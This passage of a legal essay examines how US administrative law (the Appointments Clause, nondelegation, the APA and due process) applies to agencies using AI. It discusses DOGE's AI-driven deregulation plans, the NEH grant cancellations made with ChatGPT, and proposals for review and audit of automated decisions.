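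The Appointments Clause raises a similar question. It requires the President to appoint federal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers. In *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the agency's in-house judges were officers because they held continuing positions established by law and exercised "significant authority" in taking testimony, ruling on evidence and proposing remedies.

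The test for officer status assumes that an officer is a human being. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes an officer as an "individual" in a continuing federal position in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), and the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) refers to a "person". A department head therefore could not make software an officer by appointing it.

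The Appointments Clause can require an officer to take responsibility for what the software does. The Office of Legal Counsel, drawing on a 1976 case about election regulators, explains that making rules and bringing enforcement suits count as significant authority, while gathering information does not. On that basis, a thermometer raises no difficulty, but a binding rule does, and a shut-off order probably does too. Employees may help with important work without a constitutional appointment if they act as agents of an officer who holds the power, as deputy federal marshals do. Gelblum draws the same line in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices*, arguing that delegates who do not act for a responsible officer are, in effect, occupying offices unlawfully.

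The Appointments Clause may matter most for the people who configure a system. A junior engineer who sets the pipeline threshold is deciding when companies must stop operating. If no officer reviews and adopts that number, a company could argue that the engineer has exercised significant authority without an appointment. Coglianese and Lehr raised the related possibility that courts might look harder at a system if only low-level staff had made its normative choices. On the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the vendor's engineers would fall outside the Clause because they hold no federal position. The private nondelegation doctrine would apply to them instead.

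### Statutory permission after *Loper Bright*

Most statutes name the person who decides. The Clean Air Act, for instance, calls for air quality standards that are sufficient "in the judgment of the Administrator". Does that wording allow the Administrator to adopt whatever standard a model selects?

Coglianese and Lehr gave two reasons for thinking that statutes generally permit subdelegation to machines. One was the comparison with aides and instruments, and the other was *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They found it hard to imagine a court calling an agency's decision to use machine learning unreasonable, but warned that the *Chevron* rule might change.

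In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that claims an implied power to let a machine decide now has to persuade the court that this is the best reading of the statute. Before 2024, a reasonable reading would have been enough. Keane (2025) notes that a delegation can still be implied, but objects to any presumption that unclear wording favours the agency.

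Courts may still give an agency's view some weight. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists factors that affect how much, including how thoroughly the agency considered the statute, how good its reasoning is and whether its view has been consistent over time. An agency that only recently began interpreting a 1970 statute to let software choose its standards would do badly on consistency.

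The change weakens the second reason but not the first. Supportive use should remain safe, because nobody reads "the judgment of the Administrator" to forbid research. The second reason was already weaker in 2017 than it looked, because the court in *U.S. Telecom* had refused to defer to the FCC's claim that it had an implied power to subdelegate to outsiders.

### The argument for a constitutional limit

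Mei and Broyde (2025) think the Constitution requires more than this. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, they argue that algorithms which allocate benefits or process immigration claims exercise public power, and that the people subject to that power must authorise it through representative institutions. They draw on early modern Protestant political thought, in which legitimate authority rests on mutual obligation and people may resist rulers who exceed their authority. They conclude that local communities have a right to refuse algorithmic systems, and that individuals have a right to resist systems that intrude on conscience.

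The strongest concern is that governments often adopt automated systems without legislation or public debate, and that the people affected can object only after they are harmed. A general statute written decades earlier is weak evidence that Congress accepted automated decisions. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron 2021) raises another concern by tracing agencies' legitimacy to public faith in their expertise. If Congress gave a decision to the EPA because of its scientists' expertise, letting a general-purpose model decide undermines the reason for the delegation.

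The argument overstates current law, though. Courts require Congress to authorise the decision, but have not required it to authorise each tool an agency uses. After *Consumers' Research*, a stricter rule under Article I looks unlikely for now. Mei and Broyde would also accept an algorithm that the public had properly authorised, so their theory requires consent but does not exclude machines as such.

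A narrower argument may have better prospects. *An Executive-Power Non-Delegation Doctrine for the Private Administration of Federal Law* explores whether Article II, which vests executive power in the President, limits how far private parties may administer federal law. Such a limit could affect a vendor that ran the pipeline system and issued the orders itself. It would have less bearing on software that an agency owned and operated, because the power would remain in the executive branch.

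### Nondelegation as a model for AI governance

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses the doctrine as a source of ideas about which decisions people should delegate to AI systems that regulate or manage other AI systems. Delegating to AI is like a legislature delegating to an agency, because the delegate knows more than the body that appointed it and may pursue different aims. Caputo suggests that people should delegate for limited purposes, give clear guidance and reserve some decisions for themselves. The military use of autonomous AI may be one of those reserved decisions, at least when there is no substantial human instruction and oversight.

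One of Caputo's examples is the threshold at which a company must run a full safety evaluation of a new model. An AI system could research and propose the threshold under guidance resembling an intelligible principle, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. Another example is deciding how to allocate red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. An AI system could assign them, explain its choices, and get human approval for any large shift.

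Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often does not fit the problems of AI governance. The intelligible principle test is a particularly weak part to borrow. Judges tolerate a phrase like "public interest" partly because they are reluctant to second-guess Congress. A company instructing its own AI system has no such reason to accept vague language, which would give the system very little guidance on where to set a safety threshold. In administrative law, courts outside the agency can also set its decisions aside. A company that copied only the delegation rules would have no equivalent unless it gave someone else the power to overrule it.

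## Human approval of rules drafted and cases decided by AI

Software cannot hold legal authority, so an official must approve its output before an agency acts on it. Recent federal plans would have given that official very little time to review it.

### What agencies planned and what they did

In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed to use AI to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. A tool would analyse about 200,000 regulations and mark about 100,000 for removal, according to beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, a repost of the Washington Post's account. DOGE expected to save 93% of staff hours. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, report that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal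 and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. Lawyers would also spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule, as Dooling notes in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*.

When the EPA recently tightened its limit on fine particles in the air, it changed one number. Caputo (2026) reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that this took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. At DOGE's rate, the agency would have finished with the comments in under two hours.

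The plan fell far short of its target. According to Aida's *Ticking the Boxes*, DOGE has since disbanded, and the flood of repeals it expected in late 2025 did not arrive on schedule. Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* that the administration's regulatory plan of July 2026 targets 702 rules. DOGE may have counted in smaller units than whole rules, but that is unlikely to explain the entire gap.

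The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes SweetREX, a DOGE tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and reportedly to write all of the deregulatory proposals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify their disagreement in writing.

The Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini to draft proposed rules in minutes or even seconds. It is unclear whether the department has issued a rule written this way. Its AI plans also include the more modest task of sorting public comments and detecting their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule.

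Caputo notes that agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 federal inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. One entry can be a minor office tool or a system that affects thousands of benefit claims, so the totals don't show how many decisions AI makes or how closely anyone checks them.

### A rule signed after 12 minutes

Suppose a language model recommends that OSHA repeal a rule on ladder safety. It drafts the proposal, summarises the comments and writes the final explanation. An OSHA official with authority to issue the repeal looks at it for 12 minutes and signs.

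The Constitution probably permits this. The statute gives OSHA the same guidance as before, so the result under the intelligible principle test doesn't change. If a court treated the model's vendor as a private delegate, the signature would supply the agency "say-so" that *Consumers' Research* requires. However, the Supreme Court left open whether that is enough when an outsider has chosen the policy.

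The APA requires more. An agency may adopt a rule only after considering the comments and other relevant material, and a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on that standard, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), also concerned a repeal. The federal traffic safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal, partly because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. An agency also acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or explains its decision in a way that is implausible or contradicts its own evidence.

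A model instructed to justify repealing the ladder rule could make the same mistake by never looking for a cheaper rule that still prevented falls. Ascher and Lewis match other weaknesses of language models to the faults in *State Farm*. Models can invent facts, lose track of long records and go along with a user's wrong assumptions. As models improve, they should make fewer of these errors, so this part of the argument will weaken.

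Ascher and Lewis also read the APA to mean that the agency itself should deliberate, even if the model it uses is excellent. They rely partly on *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the EPA's limits on pollution from new coal-fired power plants. The EPA had used a computer model to forecast the effects of different limits. The court accepted this but insisted that responsibility for the policy stay "with the agency rather than the computer". Ascher and Lewis conclude that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results and why it trusts them.

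Summaries of comments raise a similar problem. The same court has warned that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries. An official who has read only the model's summary cannot tell whether it is skewed.

On this reading, the 12-minute signature is unlawful even if the repeal is sensible. That seems right in principle, because a duty to consider the comments means little if nobody at the agency has to do it. But *Costle* gives this reading limited support, because the EPA's model predicted the consequences of policies that officials then compared, whereas the model in the ladder example selects the policy and generates the justification for it. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and acknowledge that agencies may never go as far as the DOGE plan. A former general counsel of DOGE has written that agencies will still need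 lawyers and policy experts for substantial work.

### Proving that nobody read it

A challenger would also have to prove that the official did not consider the record, which the *Morgan* cases make difficult. Those cases arose from a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards that reached the Supreme Court four times between 1936 and 1941.

The statute required a "full hearing" before the Secretary of Agriculture set the fees. Businesses at the stockyards complained that the Secretary had decided without hearing or reading the evidence. In 1936 the Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could collect and sift the evidence, but the person making the decision had to consider it.

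The Court later made it hard to prove that an official had broken this apparent rule against rubber-stamping. In 1941, it held that the challengers should never have been allowed to question the Secretary under oath about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with subordinates. It reasoned that judges may not be questioned about how they reached a judgment, and that officials deserve the same respect. Courts now allow such questions mainly when challengers make a strong showing of bad faith or when the agency did not adequately explain its decision at the time.

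The official who signed the ladder repeal would therefore probably never have to say how long the review took. DOGE's 12-minute figure is public only because someone leaked the slides. Dooling and Ascher report in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* that the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI but declined to disclose how. Language models also make it easier for agencies to avoid suspicion. A court may question an agency's thin explanation, but a model can write a long and competent one for almost any decision.

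### The humanities grants

In one recent case, the challengers did learn how the government had used AI. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), two DOGE employees had given ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters and copied them into the spreadsheets they used to choose which grants to cancel.

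The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald had not known ChatGPT was used. He had asked DOGE to spare some projects, though he conceded in an email that "it's your decision". DOGE staff overruled him, wrote the letters and typed his signature.

Judge Colleen McMahon, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), ruled against the government in May on three grounds:

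- The cancellations violated the First Amendment because the government had punished grant holders for their viewpoints and their association with the previous administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants. ChatGPT marked a project on Chinese American veterans as DEI, for example, but not one on veterans in West Texas.
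- DOGE had no statutory authority to decide which grants to cancel.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discriminatory sorting. McMahon answered that the government makes classifications its own when it adopts them, and called ChatGPT its "chosen instrument", as SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected* recounts. This fits the view that a court should look for the people behind an output rather than treat the machine as a delegate.

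The third ground is the closest to delegation, but the unauthorised decision-makers were DOGE's employees. The cancellations would have been just as unauthorised if those employees had sorted the grants by hand. McDonald's signature also shows less about rubber-stamping than it seems to, because he did not make the decision. The case would be harder if an official had skimmed ChatGPT's list and freely approved it.

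The evidence came out because the government's account was so poor. It first gave the court 27 documents, none of which explained how the grants were chosen. McMahon ordered the government to hand over more and allowed the challengers to investigate, which yielded about 3,700 more documents and testimony from the people involved. A judge would have less reason to demand more evidence about a rule that came with a polished explanation. The government's appeal is before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

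### Judging the rule or the work behind it

Perhaps courts should not care how an agency wrote a rule. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect judges to look mainly at the finished document. If it has good evidence, answers the important comments and considers alternatives, a court is unlikely to ask what AI did. If it doesn't, the court will strike it down whether or not the agency used AI. They point out that agencies already fell far short of the APA's ideal of deliberation, since they largely settle a rule before taking comments and often hire contractors to read them. Cary Coglianese told Government Executive that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces.

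Dooling objects that an official who has a duty to give reasons must not outsource writing them. People discover that an argument doesn't work by writing it out, so an official who skips the writing can easily skip the thinking too. Editing a machine's draft is not enough, because busy people tend to accept the framing they are given. Dooling regards "human in the loop", the usual promise that a person will check an automated system, as a demotion for the person who ought to be in charge.

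Jones and Ünel are probably right about what courts will do, especially given the *Morgan* cases. Dooling's rule would also be hard to enforce and would rule out many documents that contractors now draft. It would not require Cabinet secretaries to write their own rules, since Dooling treats a rule as the work of the whole agency. But a court that reads only the finished rule will not see the pressure on the employees who reviewed it. With SweetREX, employees who agreed with the software could move on, while those who disagreed had to write a justification, so they had good reason not to object.

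Jones and Ünel suggest having a model set out three options with their advantages and disadvantages, so that the agency has to choose. Choosing among options is better than approving a single draft, although the model still selects the three options. Caputo would require officials to give their own reasons when they approve a recommendation in the highest-stakes decisions, which would at least remove the incentive to agree.

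### Automated decisions in individual cases

Adjudication differs from rulemaking because due process protects the person whose case the agency is deciding. Someone who stands to lose a disability benefit has a right to fair procedure that Congress cannot take away, but due process ordinarily gives nobody a right to a hearing on a general rule.

The nondelegation doctrine offers that claimant almost no help. The Social Security Act defines disability as an inability to do substantial work because of a medical condition that is expected to last at least a year or end in death, which is ample guidance under the intelligible principle test. The claimant objects that the agency misapplied this definition or refused to explain how it applied it.

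In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a review on paper and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court ruled against him, since he could have a hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won. Suppose now that software recommends denying a claim and an examiner confirms it with a click. The factors would apply as follows:

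1. *The private interest.* A long wait for income may be a severe loss. The Court thought it less severe for disability benefits than for welfare, which goes only to people in financial need.
2. *The risk of error, and how much another safeguard would reduce it.* A second human review helps only if the reviewer actually disagrees sometimes. An explanation of which evidence counted against the claim may help more, because the claimant can then correct a mistake.
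3. *The government's interest, including cost.* Hearings are expensive. But a system that can process thousands of claims can also draft an explanation for each one, so it is harder for the agency to plead that explanations cost too much.

Caputo warns that a language model's explanation may cite evidence that is not in the file, or factors that did not affect the result. Caputo proposes checking the model's citations against the record and testing its stated reasons on similar cases.

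In *Mathews*, the Court accepted a system that had an overall reversal rate of 3.3% by the government's count. Courts have rejected other procedures with error rates of about 50%. These figures do not set a range for judging how much error is too much in an AI system. The other side in *Mathews* cited a rate of 58.6% for the same system, counting only decisions that people had appealed after a first reconsideration, and the Court cautioned against relying on bare statistics.

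For example, if an agency denies 10,000 claims, 1,000 people appeal and 500 win, the reversal rate is 50% of appeals but 5% of denials. If another 1,000 people had good claims but did not appeal, the agency was wrong in 15% of its denials. But some of the 500 may have won by submitting new medical evidence, in which case the original decision was not necessarily a mistake.

Developers measure a machine-learning system's test error by setting aside some past cases and counting how often the system's answer differs from the recorded one. If the recorded answers came from examiners who were too strict, a system that copies their strictness will score well. The average error rate can also mislead, because a system with a 3% error rate that denies one claim in ten could be wrong in 30% of its denials if all its errors are denials. A court should ask for the error rate among denials, based on a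 fresh review of a random sample that includes people who never appealed.

Rulings on older automated systems, most of them simpler than today's AI, also dealt largely with fair procedure. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho held that an unreliable formula for setting disabled people's care budgets violated due process. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim over performance scores that they could not check because the vendor kept its method secret. That same year, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against an algorithm that allotted hours of home care, because the state had not given the public notice that a statute required. None of these rulings rested on the nondelegation doctrine.

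### A file on each system

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would record the system's purpose, data, test results, known failures, changes and vendor restrictions, and name the officials responsible. The dossier would be part of the record that courts review, and it would be less detailed for low-stakes systems.

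It would also state whether people review the outputs and whether they ever disagree. Under the *Morgan* cases, a challenger could not question the official who signed, but could still use this information to show that reviewers had approved 10,000 recommendations in a row, or had approved them faster than anyone could read them.

Under a second proposal, Caputo would require the agency to update the file, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a change to the model significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or particular groups. For example, a new version might deny the same share of disability claims as before but give more weight to medical evidence and less to work history. Claimants would need to prepare their cases differently, even though no regulation had changed. If an update alters the standard the agency applies, Caputo argues that the agency has in effect amended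 its rule and must follow the APA's procedure for amendments.

In return, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had put its system through a proper independent audit. Challengers could still point to specific flaws, such as a bias the audit missed. The safest course would be for Congress to enact these requirements, because the Supreme Court generally forbids judges to require procedures that the APA does not.

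The proposals suit benefit claims better than rules. Auditors can test for patterns across thousands of similar claims, but OSHA repeals its ladder rule only once. Even if an audit showed that the model summarises comments accurately, a court would not know whether the official had weighed them. For mass adjudication, the harder problem is choosing a remedy when a system fails its audit. Cancelling every decision could leave millions of people waiting for new ones. Caputo would therefore often have the court return the matter to the agency and leave the existing decisions in place, unless the system had systematically denied benefits to people entitled to them.
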